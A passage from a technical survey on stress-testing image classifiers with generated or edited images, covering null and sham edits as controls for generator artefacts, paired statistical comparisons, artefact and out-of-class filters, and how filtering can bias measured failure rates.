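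The samples are also small. The paper reports 781 targeted edits, and its percentages are consistent with 387 random edits. With 576 originals, CLIP's 6.1-point drop on random edits has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the 95% interval is from just below zero to about 12.5. ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop on targeted edits is more certain, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Both standard errors are probably too low because they were calculated as if all the pictures were independent, and several edits could come from one photograph.

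Since the sets differ in size, they also differ in their mix of classes. The filters accepted more edits of swimming caps than of hockey pucks, and edited swimming caps were among the hardest pictures for all the classifiers. If a hypothetical classifier scored 50% on swimming caps and 82% on everything else, raising the share of swimming caps from 7% to 17% would lower its overall accuracy by 3.2 points, even if no pictures were edited. Comparing each edited picture with its own source photograph would remove this problem.

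Prabhu and colleagues use a different measure to compare types of edit. They take the absolute change in the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class,

$$\Delta p = \big|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\big|$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the edited picture and $y$ the correct class, and they average it over the pictures. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes in the kind of picture. Because $\Delta p$ cannot be negative, small random rises and falls add up instead of cancelling. A reconstruction can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still have a clearly positive average $\Delta p$, so each type of edit needs a null edit scored on the same measure. Background edits need one most, since they preserve the least of the original. Raters also gave them the lowest mark for carrying out the requested change, 3.3 out of 5, partly because the software sometimes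 altered the wrong region.

### Redrawn backgrounds in *ImageNet-E*

Li and colleagues ran a null edit on 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes, partly noising each photograph and then denoising it with the steering strength $\lambda$ set to zero. They report the results for each classifier separately, averaged over five runs. In the real edits, they steered the background towards complexity with $\lambda=20$ and towards simplicity with $\lambda=-20$.

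This null edit differs from a *LANCE* reconstruction in two ways. The diffusion model works directly on pixels, so there is no autoencoder to blur fine detail. The software also restores the original animal at every step, with very little noise added by the last step, so the animal's pixels stay almost unchanged. The null edit therefore tests how a classifier responds to a redrawn background around a nearly untouched animal, but not how it responds when a generator redraws the animal's fur.

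The treatment is harsher in another respect, because the software adds random noise instead of inverting the photograph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that denoising may change the background. Part of the loss on their null edit may therefore come from new content, in which case subtracting all of it would remove too much.

The table shows how many percentage points each classifier lost. The last column is the loss on complex backgrounds minus the loss on the null edit.

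| Classifier | Original accuracy | Null edit | Simpler background | More complex background | Complex minus null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 11.38 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised pictures | 91.57% | 2.23 | 7.61 | 12.19 | 9.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.96% | 0.66 | 4.75 | 13.62 | 12.96 |
| ViT-B | 95.38% | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 7.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 4.17 |
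| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.01% | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 10.40 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 93.68% | 2.17 | 9.82 | 11.83 | 9.66 |

Li and colleagues call the loss on the null edit negligible next to the losses from their edits. That is fair for ResNet-50, where the null-edit loss makes up 15% of the loss on complex backgrounds. But it makes up 32% for zero-shot CLIP, which matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

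The two CLIP rows, which show the same network before and after further training on ImageNet, suggest a reason. The training cut the accuracy loss on the null edit from 4.88 points to 2.17. Before it, CLIP was less accurate on these photographs and probably gave more of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so a slight disturbance could overturn them. If so, the same artefact will also reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar scenes, which this null edit cannot measure.

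### When subtraction reverses the order

Before the null-edit loss is subtracted, zero-shot CLIP appears more sensitive to complex backgrounds than ResNet-50, losing 15.28 points against 13.35. After subtraction, CLIP loses less than ResNet-50, 10.40 points against 11.38, so the correction changes which classifier a tester would recommend for cluttered scenes.

The difference after subtraction is only 0.98 points, so sampling error matters. If the four sets of answers were independent, the standard error would be

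$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\Big[A^{m}_{\text{null}}\big(1-A^{m}_{\text{null}}\big) + A^{m}_{\text{edit}}\big(1-A^{m}_{\text{edit}}\big)\Big]}$$

where $m$ runs over the two classifiers and $n$ is 4,352. This gives about 1.2 points, and a 95% interval for the difference from −1.4 to 3.4. The original order is not firm either, because the 1.93 points between the unadjusted losses have a standard error of about the same size.

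Both classifiers saw the same pictures, so their answers are not independent, and comparing them picture by picture could be more precise. That would probably still not make the reversal statistically significant. For 0.98 points to exceed two standard errors, the two classifiers could respond differently to the new background on at most about a tenth of the photographs. Each lost more than a tenth of them, so more than half of their losses would have to fall on the same pictures.

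The reversal also depends on the scale. ResNet-50 lost 12.5% of the answers it got right on the null edit, and CLIP lost 13.8%, so on this relative scale CLIP again appears more sensitive. On simpler backgrounds, CLIP lost more than ResNet-50 both before and after subtraction. It is therefore unclear from these data which model depends more on backgrounds.

Comparisons between versions of ResNet-50 are more informative. Li and colleagues tested a version trained on stylised pictures to make it rely more on shape. It lost 2.23 points on the null edit, slightly more than the ordinary version, so relying more on shape did not protect it from a redrawn background. This does not rule out texture as a cause of failure in general, because the animals kept their own texture.

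The adversarially trained version was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. It lost the least on the null edit, 0.66 points, but it lost 13.62 on complex backgrounds, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. If the faint traces in the null edit had caused most of the failures on complex backgrounds, this network should have lost fewer points there than the others. The cause must be either the new content or some stronger artefact that appears only when the software controls the background.

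### Steering in the opposite direction

The simpler backgrounds help to separate those two possibilities. They come from the same procedure, with the same steering strength but the opposite sign, so they are the closest thing in *ImageNet-E* to a sham edit. A sham edit alters the picture about as strongly as the real one but should not affect the class. Li and colleagues expected animals to be easier to recognise against simple backgrounds, but ResNet-50 lost 7.30 points and zero-shot CLIP lost 11.56.

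More than half of ResNet-50's loss on complex backgrounds also appears when the software makes the backgrounds simpler. With the simpler backgrounds as the control, the loss from complexity is about 6.1 points for ResNet-50 and 3.7 for CLIP, compared with 11.4 and 10.4 when the null edit is the control.

The lower figures need as much caution as the higher ones. Simplifying a background may erase the reeds that help a classifier recognise a heron, in which case part of the 7.30 points reflects a real dependence on context. The two directions may also leave different artefacts, one making backgrounds unnaturally smooth and the other unnaturally busy. Steering did produce unnatural texture when Li and colleagues increased only the high frequencies. The backgrounds became noisy instead of richly detailed, so the team steered the whole spectrum.

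They also tried batch-norm adaptation, which replaces the feature averages that a network stored during training with averages from the test pictures. This often restores some accuracy when noise or blur has shifted all the pictures in the same way. On the complex backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.33%. This is evidence against a uniform shift in texture as the cause of the failures, but artefacts that vary from picture to picture, or that disturb only the area around the animal, could still have contributed.

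A null edit of this kind could not validate the hardest background test in *ImageNet-E*. In that test, an image classifier's loss guides the software, instead of complexity, to find the background that makes the animal hardest to classify. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 29.92 points. This search can exploit any pattern that misleads a network, including patterns that no real background contains, and the null edit involves no such search.

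### Edits that move the animal

Li and colleagues also changed the size, position and orientation of the animals. A separate inpainting model first removes the animal and fills the hole. The software then resizes, moves or rotates the cut-out animal and blends it into the filled background over 25 denoising steps. The null edit for backgrounds skips the removal, filling and resizing, and Li and colleagues note that removal may leave artefacts. Subtracting 1.97 points from ResNet-50's loss of 21.26 on very small animals would therefore not correct for the procedure that produced those pictures.

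A suitable null edit would remove the animal, fill the hole, and blend the animal back in at its original size and place. One of the real edits goes through the same stages but makes the animal as large as the frame allows. ResNet-50 lost only 2.71 points on it. But a larger animal is probably easier to recognise, and it covers most of the filled hole, so this small loss does not put an upper limit on the loss that removal can cause.

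The position test shows how much a matched comparison can change a result. ResNet-50 was 26.46 points less accurate on randomly placed animals than on the original photographs. Those animals had also all been shrunk to 5% of the picture, and ResNet-50 was 21.26 points less accurate on animals of that size in their usual place than on the originals. Both edited sets had gone through removal, filling and blending, so moving the animal lowered accuracy by 5.20 points, about a fifth of the full drop.

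### Matching the sham to the edit

A better control would copy every setting of the real edit and change only what it asks for. The mask, the number of steps, the depth of noising, the guidance weight and the share of copied attention maps should all be the same. For the dog sled in mist, the sham might turn the snowy pines behind the team into snowy rocks. Running it alongside a plain reconstruction splits the loss into three parts:

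$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{edit}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{null}}) + (A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{sham}}) + (A_{\text{sham}} - A_{\text{edit}})$$

The performance drop has three parts: the drop from regenerating the picture, the drop from a strong edit to something irrelevant, and the further drop from the change under test. For ResNet-50 in *LANCE*, with random edits standing in for the irrelevant edit, these are 0.0, 1.0 and 4.8 points.

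A tester cannot be sure in advance that a sham edit is irrelevant to the classifier. If the sham uses pines, for example, the classifier might depend on them, and the drop in performance would then include a semantic weakness that the tester mistakes for an artefact. Using several shams reduces this risk. If shams with rocks, a fence and a distant hut all lower performance by about the same amount, the editing is a more likely cause than three separate weaknesses of equal size.

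Using the same settings does not guarantee the same amount of change, because one caption may make the software redraw much more than another. *What Generation Knows* (2026), which studies models that both generate and interpret pictures, matches the amount of change directly. It first finds the region that an edit altered. It then measures the size of the alteration by squaring the change in each of the three colours at every pixel of that region, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It makes a control with the same amount of change in the same region, using image operations that do not move, reshape, add or redraw the subject. If several candidates qualify, the method keeps the one that looks most like the original.

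Matching the sham edit to the real edit in size rules out a difference in the amount of change. It does not reproduce the kind of change, because an operation that redraws nothing probably leaves none of the traces that a diffusion model leaves. To control for artefacts, the tester would have to keep the matching rule and make the sham with the same generator, for instance by trying several irrelevant captions and choosing the one whose change is closest in size to the real edit's.

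The position of the sham matters too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) examines multimodal models that act as judges, and it applies the same editing operation to a region that has no bearing on the verdict. It assumes that the probability of a changed verdict is

$$\pi_E = c(E) + \alpha$$

with $c(E)$ as the effect of the content that edit $E$ changes and $\alpha$ as the effect of the operation's traces. The irrelevant edit has $c=0$, so subtracting its result leaves the content effect alone. The paper notes that this fails if a judge notices the traces only where they fall on something relevant. An object classifier could well behave in that way, ignoring a seam in the sky and responding to one along a dog's back.

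The resulting scores are differences between two probabilities. Replacing the paper's main control with this one changed them by 0.025 on average, and by at most 0.125, across 32 combinations of judge and dataset. The choice of control therefore usually mattered little for those judges. The two *LANCE* controls disagreed much more, so the same may not hold for classifiers.

### Checking that the edit did its job

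A matched sham edit is of little use if the real edit damaged the object, and some recent studies check for such damage before they look at any model's answers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests classifiers for shortcuts, such as recognising a water bird by the water. It compared three image editors on 200 pictures per dataset and chose one using a rule fixed beforehand. Under that rule, an edit counts only if an automatic validator accepts it, a separate detector confirms that the requested change is present, and the object's pixels stay intact.

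*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the region the edit is meant to change and very little outside it, after allowing for slight shifts of the whole image. This catches much unintended content change. But a latent diffusion model redraws every pixel, so the limit outside the region has to allow faint changes, and an image can pass with traces of the generator throughout. Applying the same limits to the sham edits would at least keep them comparable with the real edits.

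Medical classifiers allow another check because one network often predicts several findings at once. In the examples in *PRISM*, editing one attribute of an image moved only that attribute's output across its decision threshold, even when the image had other attributes. Artefacts that disturbed the classifier as a whole should have moved the other outputs too. The check is coarse because an output can shift a long way without crossing its threshold, and an artefact in the edited region may affect only the finding located there.

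### Several seeds and paired counts

Software can produce many different versions of the same edit to a photograph. When a method adds random noise, the tester can repeat both the sham and the real edit with several seeds, the numbers that fix the noise. Deterministic inversion has no seed to vary, but the tester can instead make small changes to the wording of the caption or to the attention settings. If a classifier fails on one misty sled in ten, an accident of generation is a plausible cause. Failure on all ten suggests that the cause is the mist, or an artefact that the request for mist always produces. Li and colleagues ran their tests five times but report only the averages, so readers cannot tell which pattern occurred.

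The most useful pictures to inspect are those that a classifier gets right in the original and the sham but wrong in the real edit. Counting only these pictures exaggerates the effect of the requested content. Suppose the content makes no difference, and the sham and the real edit each overturn a random 5% of the classifier's correct answers. Then 4.75% of the pictures it originally got right will be right in the sham and wrong in the real edit. The tester therefore also has to count the pictures that are wrong in the sham and right in the real edit.

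An invented example with 1,000 photographs shows the calculation.

| | Right on the real edit | Wrong on the real edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the sham** | 750 | 110 |
| **Wrong on the sham** | 40 | 100 |

With $b=110$ and $c=40$, the content effect is $(b-c)/n$, or 7.0 points, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

which comes to 1.2 points. Treating the two accuracies, 86% and 79%, as if they came from separate sets of photographs would give 1.7. The 40 reverse cases also indicate how many of the 110 failures could have come from instability alone, so a tester who inspects the 110 should not expect every one to reveal a weakness. When there are several seeds per photograph, the calculation should use each photograph's average and not count every seed as a new photograph.

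### A paired control from 2026

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design, although it tests models that answer questions about pictures and not object classifiers. It used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove an object from each of 500 pictures, and ran the same editor on the same pictures with an instruction to preserve everything. It then measured how far the answer probabilities of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, moved from their values on the original:

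$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_{a,k} - p_{b,k}|$$

Here $p_{a,k}$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original picture, and $p_{b,k}$ is its probability for the edited picture. The measure runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

| When the model answered | Edit | Mean shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | Preserve everything | 0.0348 | 3.6% |
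| Before explaining | Remove an object | 0.0960 | 9.4% |
| After reasoning in writing | Preserve everything | 0.0787 | 8.0% |
| After reasoning in writing | Remove an object | 0.1381 | 13.8% |

Because the pictures are the same, the study reports paired differences. Removal shifted the probabilities by 0.061 more than the null edit when the model answered first (95% interval 0.042 to 0.081), and by 0.060 more when it reasoned first (0.028 to 0.092). The study concludes that reconstruction artefacts alone do not explain the shifts, and both intervals support this because they exclude zero. But the editor itself had a substantial effect, since the null edit's shift was 36% as large as removal's in one condition and 57% as large in the other. Written reasoning may have amplified small differences between the pictures.

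These percentages are not shares of a total, because the measure cannot fall below zero and the shifts from an artefact and from a missing object may partly cancel, so they need not add up. The amount of artefact may also differ between the null edit and the real one, since an editor that has to preserve everything can leave untouched the region it would otherwise fill.

The study's other check addresses that last problem by comparing the removal of objects relevant to the question with the removal of irrelevant ones, as sorted by a language model. Removing an irrelevant object is a full-strength sham edit, because the software still has to erase something and fill the hole. The study treats this comparison as exploratory because it relies on automatic labels. None of these recent studies combines a dose-matched sham from the same generator, repeated seeds and a paired count for an image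 classifier, although each part is in one of them or would take little work to add.

Researchers can also use shams to test the people who check the pictures. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), raters decided whether a further modification had changed the result of an edit. Some of the 180 items were placebos, which the researchers had only re-encoded, with no visible difference, and the file names did not identify them. The share of placebos that raters marked as changed measures how often they report a change that is not there. In a stress test, people who judge whether a picture still shows its class could receive originals, shams and real edits in random order. If they reject 5% of the real edits and 4% of the originals, the edits have made few labels false, and most of the rejections reflect doubtful labels or careless answers.

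## Removing artefact-heavy images with detectors and other filters

Null edits and sham edits estimate how much the editing process adds to a classifier's failures. A tester can also try to discard the worst images before running the classifier. Whether this helps depends on what the filter scores, which may be whether a generator made the image, how visible its defects are, or whether it still shows the labelled class. These properties can vary separately. For example, a generated image of a husky can have no visible defects, and a generated image of a dog sled can show the sled clearly even if the driver has seven fingers.

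In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) studied how a medical repository might screen incoming chest X-rays, and found that ratings of visible quality were almost useless for telling generated images from real ones. MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical vision-language model, rated each X-ray's technical quality, and the team trained a simple classifier to predict from eight of these ratings whether the X-ray was generated. The classifier flagged as generated 1.0% of the real X-rays, 1.3% of those from a generator called Cheff and 2.0% of those in SynthCheX, a collection from another generator. A second classifier, which used a vision network's features instead, flagged all the Cheff images and 93.5% of SynthCheX.

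However, MedGemma's ratings are a noisy measure of visible quality. When the team blurred X-rays, shrank them or added noise, MedGemma rated the clean copy higher in 650 of 1,800 pairs and the damaged copy higher in 426. More accurate ratings might have predicted origin somewhat better. The result also suggests caution in using vision-language models to score test images for defects.

### Whether a generator made the image

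Filtering with a perfect detector would remove every generated test image. The detector that flagged 93.5% of SynthCheX is a logistic regression on features from DINOv3, trained on 1,500 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,500 Cheff images, with none from SynthCheX's generator. It would leave only 323 of 6,000 generated test images. It could not distinguish those 323 from real X-rays, but nothing suggests that they are free of the artefacts that disturb a classifier.

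The tester could instead use the detector's graded score and drop, say, the highest-scoring tenth of the images. But the score reflects how confidently the detector separates an image from real ones, which need not match how much the artefacts lower the classifier's accuracy. For example, some detectors flag photographs that have only been through an autoencoder, yet inverting and regenerating photographs in *LANCE* left ResNet-50's accuracy unchanged.

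The score also depends on the detector's training. Shahriyar and colleagues trained a detector on Cheff images alone, and it missed 311 of the 5,000 SynthCheX images. A detector trained on SynthCheX alone missed 114 of the 1,000 Cheff images, and one trained on both missed none. An image that gets a borderline score from one detector may therefore get a clear-cut score from another.

Some of the score may be unrelated to generation. A classifier that used only six simple pixel statistics flagged 60% of the Cheff images and 56% of the SynthCheX images. Image collections can differ in brightness and contrast for many reasons, and a filter based on these differences would remove dark or low-contrast images whether or not they had artefacts.

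### False alarms on real images

Testers usually set a detector's threshold on real images. Shahriyar and colleagues scored $n = 3{,}000$ further NIH X-rays, and for each new image $x$ with score $s(x)$ they calculated

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

which is roughly the share of real X-rays that look at least as suspicious as $x$. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is 0.05 or less. If new real images come from the same source as the 3,000, at most 5% of them should be flagged on average. On new NIH X-rays the rate was 4.8%, or 110 of 2,297.

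The team then applied the same threshold to 957 real X-rays from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University. The detector flagged 568 (59.4%). A detector built on MedGemma's medically trained image encoder flagged 152 (15.9%). The study does not identify which difference between the collections caused the false alarms, but it cannot have been generation, because the X-rays were real. In a stress test, an unusual kind of scene could likewise raise the score, and the filter would then remove the scenes the tester wanted to study.

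Resetting the detector's threshold only partly corrects for compression. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the detector flagged 820 of 1,000 real NIH X-rays. Resetting the threshold on compressed X-rays reduced this to 65, but the number of SynthCheX images it caught fell from 987 in 1,000 to 486. A new threshold can correct for the shift that compression caused in all the scores, but not for the increased overlap between the scores of real and generated images, which lowered the AUC from 0.987 to 0.841. Training on processed copies as well as originals raised the share of SynthCheX images caught by an average of 15 percentage points across 13 kinds of processing.

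Natural texture can also cause false alarms. The detector built by Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FerretNet*, compares each pixel with its neighbours. For a pixel $x_{i,j}$, it takes the surrounding square of 3 by 3 pixels, replaces the centre with zero, and subtracts the median of the nine values:

$$r_{i,j} = x_{i,j} - \mathrm{median}\big(\mathcal{N}_{i,j} \cup \{0\}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_{i,j}$ contains the eight neighbours. A small network then classifies the resulting map. Liang and colleagues trained it on pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses from one older generator, and it averaged 97.1% accuracy across test sets covering 22 generators.

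Examples of the detector's errors suggest that its map depends partly on what the image shows, although Liang and colleagues describe it as independent of content. The network classified photographs of layered rock as generated, apparently because the layers are regular and have sharp edges, and it also misclassified a photograph of a bear on grassland. It classified a generated giraffe as real, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the large area of clear sky, where there is too little local variation to measure. These are individual examples with no error rate, and the high average accuracy suggests that such mistakes were uncommon in the test sets. However, a stress test may consist largely of images with unusual backgrounds, and filtering it with this detector could remove huskies in front of rock faces while keeping huskies under clear skies.

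File format matters even more here than it did for the X-rays. On one group of test sets, JPEG compression at the highest quality setting reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 55.1%, and compression at quality 75 reduced it to 50.2%, which is chance.

### Detectors that locate visible defects

Other detectors look for faults a person could point to. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffDoctor*, trained a network that gives every pixel a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs to a defect. They count three kinds of defect: distorted shapes such as bent hands or garbled words, unreasonable content such as an extra limb, and watermarks. Their list omits unnatural fine texture, and they exclude faults that take reasoning to notice, such as an object floating without support.

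Older generators drew hands and faces so badly that nearly every example of them in earlier training data was faulty, and artefact detectors trained on that data learned to flag hands and faces even when they were correct. Wang and colleagues added real photographs as examples without defects. They then had people label about 2,000 difficult generated images from better models, in which some hands were right and others wrong. Finally, they added enough images labelled by the detector itself to bring the total above a million. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted confidence, in per cent, after each addition.

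| Training data | Difficult benchmark images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier annotations | 1.601 | 0.979 |
| Plus real photographs | 1.167 | 0.029 |
| Plus difficult generated images | 0.504 | 0.003 |
| Plus a million automatic labels | 0.337 | 0.002 |

Adding real photographs nearly eliminated the error on real photographs but cut the error on the benchmark by only about a quarter. A defect detector tested only on photographs could therefore seem reliable while still flagging well-drawn hands in generated images.

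Wang and colleagues built the detector to improve generators. They adjusted the generator FLUX.1 to lower the detector's confidence that its images contained artefacts. The share of images with at least one pixel scored above 0.5 fell from 82.66% to 22.00%. They appear to have used the same detector for both training and final scoring, so the fall may overstate the improvement. When 24 people compared images from before and after the adjustment, they preferred the new version for its lack of artefacts 63.64% of the time, a much smaller advantage.

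Rejecting every image with even one suspicious pixel would have discarded more than four-fifths of FLUX.1's output, though the prompts were deliberately difficult and mostly involved people, animals and writing. The detector also locates each defect, so a tester could count only those that overlap the labelled object and keep images such as the dog sled with the seven-fingered driver.

A detector can also look for abnormal shapes without any examples of defects. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration, 2025) describes such a method for generated mammograms. The method traces the outline of the breast and records how sharply it turns at each point. It then divides the outline into 64 sections, adds up the turning in each, and summarises how often small and large totals occur. The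 outline should, for example, have one sharp turn at the nipple.

An isolation forest then scores how unusual each summary is. The algorithm splits the data at random until each case stands alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual cases. Deshpande and colleagues trained it only on mammograms from patients, then used it to rank two generated sets, one from a latent diffusion model and one from StyleGAN2. They divided each ranking into the most unusual 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%.

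Three imaging scientists compared 30 images from each set in pairs and chose the image in each pair with the more abnormal shape. Each figure is the average percentage of comparisons in which they chose an image from that band.

| Band | Latent diffusion | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most unusual 1% | 66% | 68% |
| Next 9% | 47% | 43% |
| Remaining 90% | 37% | 39% |

The readers therefore broadly agreed with the ranking. Deshpande and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 for finding the images that the readers considered abnormal. Those figures come from 30 images per set, ten from each band of the method's own ranking. This sample contains many extreme cases, which are easier to rank, so the AUC across a whole generated set could be lower.

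Rare anatomy can score as badly as a defect. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the method on real patients' mammograms, the images it rated most unusual included skin folds, missing nipples and atypical outlines of the kind that surgical scars can cause. The worst-scoring generated shapes had no counterpart among the patients, but some in the middle band resembled these real cases. Removing the 10% of generated images rated most unusual could therefore also remove realistic images of unusual patients, on whom a diagnostic classifier may most need testing. The method examines only the breast's outline, not the tissue inside it. The study also did not test whether the abnormal images affect diagnosis.

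### Whether the image still shows its class

A class filter looks for out-of-class images, generated images that no longer show the class in their label. Dünkel and colleagues needed one for *CNS-Bench*, because a strong snow or cartoon effect can destroy the object. Their filter calculates four similarities for each image $I_k$ at strength $k$. Two compare the image with a text $p$, using CLIP:

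$$A_{\text{text}} = \cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{img}}(I_k),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

For a husky in snow, one text is "A picture of a husky" and the other is "A picture of a husky in heavy snow". The other two similarities compare the image's features $\mathcal{F}_k$ with those of the same picture at strength zero:

$$A_{\text{feat}} = \cos(\mathcal{F}_0, \mathcal{F}_k)$$

One uses CLIP features and the other uses DINOv2 features. Each similarity has its own threshold, chosen so that it alone would remove more than 90% of out-of-class images. The filter rejects an image when at least two of the four similarities fall below their thresholds. None of the four relies on a network trained on ImageNet, because such a network might make the same mistakes as the classifiers being tested.

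| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Valid images removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match alone | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four similarities, two votes | 88% | 12% | 88% |

Both filters catch nearly the same share of out-of-class images, but CLIP alone discards three times as many valid ones. CLIP alone classifies 90% of out-of-class images and 64% of valid images correctly. Its overall accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of images of each kind. That average is 65%, so close to 64% that out-of-class images can have made up at most about 8% of the set. Most of the images that either filter removed were therefore valid.

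The labels behind these figures came partly from people and partly from software. Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, then dropped every series whose unaltered image was doubtful, which left about 18,000 images. They accepted about 15,000 of these as valid without human inspection because a DINOv2 classifier and one of three ImageNet classifiers recognised the object and the CLIP match was good. Two graduate students examined each of the remaining 2,700 or so, and an image counted as out of class if either student judged it to be.

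DINOv2 thus helped decide which images were valid and also supplied one of the filter's four similarities, which probably makes the combined filter look better than it is. The team also appears to have chosen the thresholds on the same labelled images. The advantage over CLIP alone is large enough that it would probably remain in a fairer test, but 12% may be too low for new images, especially for the twelve disturbances missing from the labelled set.

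Some filtering was necessary because, of 2,966 pictures that started out as good examples, only 2,110 still clearly showed their class at the greatest strength. Without a filter, ResNet-50's accuracy fell too far because many of its errors were on images with wrong labels. With CLIP alone as the filter, accuracy fell less than it did on human-approved images because CLIP had removed valid but difficult ones. The combined filter gave a curve close to the one for human-approved images.

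When a series is kept only if every image passes, wrongful rejections remove a larger share of series than of images. If a filter wrongly rejected 36% of valid images independently, only $0.64^6$, or 7%, of series with six valid images would survive. With a 12% rejection rate, 46% would survive. The actual survival rates are higher because rejections concentrate at high strengths and so are not independent.

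### A lower failure rate with no artefacts removed

An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. A test set has 1,000 valid images, 800 easy and 200 hard, and no artefacts. The classifier fails on 5% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones, so it makes 40 + 100 = 140 errors, a failure rate of 14%. A filter then removes 5% of the easy images and 36% of the hard ones.

| | Images before | Failures before | Images after | Failures after |
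|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 760 | 38 |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 128 | 64 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 888 | 102 (11.5%) |

The failure rate falls by 2.5 points because the filtered set contains fewer hard images; the classifier is exactly as weak on those images as before. A tester who believed that the filter removed artefacts would wrongly attribute the 2.5 points to them.

More generally, let $r$ be the probability that the filter removes an image and $f$ the probability that the classifier fails on it. The failure rate after filtering is

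$$F' = F - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, f)}{1-\bar r}$$

where $F$ is the rate before filtering and $\bar r$ is the share of images removed. In the example the covariance is 0.0223 and $\bar r$ is 0.112, which gives the same fall of 2.5 points. A filter lowers the failure rate whenever it tends to remove the images on which the classifier fails. It makes no difference to the formula whether those images are hard because of artefacts, wrong labels, or mist in front of a sled.

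Quality filters can select by content even on real images. MedGemma's quality check passed 83.1% of the NIH X-rays taken from back to front, the usual view, but only 47.5% of those taken from front to back with portable equipment at the bedside. Shahriyar and colleagues attribute the difference to poorer positioning and more medical apparatus in bedside images. A classifier tested only on the images that passed would receive far fewer bedside images than it would in a hospital.

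Running the filter on real photographs provides a comparison. If removing the worst-scoring photographs also lowers the classifier's failure rate, the filter is selecting easier content, and that may explain at least part of the improvement on generated images.

### Human ratings as the reference

To know whether a filter removes the right images, the tester needs a judgement made independently of the filter. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used 364 human evaluations to check images from three kinds of generator on five classification tasks. The evaluators judged whether each image was a valid input and whether its label still applied.

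The benchmark particularly needed these judgements because its software searched for failures. It started from an image that the classifier recognised and made random changes to the generator's latent vector, keeping the versions with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \ne \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. The search stopped when this became negative, which means that the classifier preferred another class. Drawing an object of another class is an easy way to achieve that. The software kept latent vectors within the range seen during the generator's training, to avoid unrealistic images, but such a limit cannot guarantee that the label still fits. On complex tasks such as ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and kept their labels than the simpler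 generators did.

People can evaluate a filter with the same two questions if they rate both removed and kept images without knowing which are which. In *CNS-Bench*, two people each checked 300 images that had passed the filter, and three were out of class. This suggests that few of the remaining images are out of class (95% interval roughly 0.3% to 3%), but it cannot show how many good images the filter discarded.

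The most informative figures are the percentages of valid images that the filter removes from those the classifier got right and from those it got wrong. If the filter removes 5% of the valid images classified correctly and 36% of those misclassified, it will hide classifier failures. With 200 valid misclassified images, the standard error of the 36% would be about 3.4 percentage points, so even a modest rating study would be enough to detect a difference this large.

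People cannot provide a reference for traces they cannot see, so the tester can instead pass photographs through the generator's autoencoder and check that the artefact score rises by a similar amount for every kind of scene. If it rises much more for forests than for open snow, a single threshold will filter the two kinds of scene differently.

### Failure rates by artefact score

The tester can also keep every image and sort the results by score. The images compared need to have the same content, because scenes that produce high scores may also be hard to classify. In another invented example, the tester runs a classifier on generated dog sleds in two settings.

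| Setting | Low artefact score | High artefact score |
|---|---|---|
| Open snow | 20 of 400 fail (5%) | 5 of 100 fail (5%) |
| Dense forest | 30 of 100 fail (30%) | 120 of 400 fail (30%) |
| Both together | 50 of 500 fail (10%) | 125 of 500 fail (25%) |

Across all settings combined, the classifier fails two and a half times as often on images with high artefact scores as on those with low scores, but within each setting the failure rate does not depend on the score. Deleting the high-scoring half would lower the overall failure rate from 17.5% to 10%, entirely because it removes forest images.

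To summarise many settings in one figure per band, the tester can average the failure rates with fixed weights:

$$F_b = \sum_g w_g\, f_{g,b}$$

Here $f_{g,b}$ is the failure rate for setting $g$ in score band $b$, and $w_g$ is that setting's share of the whole test set. In the example, the weighted failure rate is 17.5% in both bands. Because every band uses the same weights, a difference between bands cannot come from a different mix of settings.

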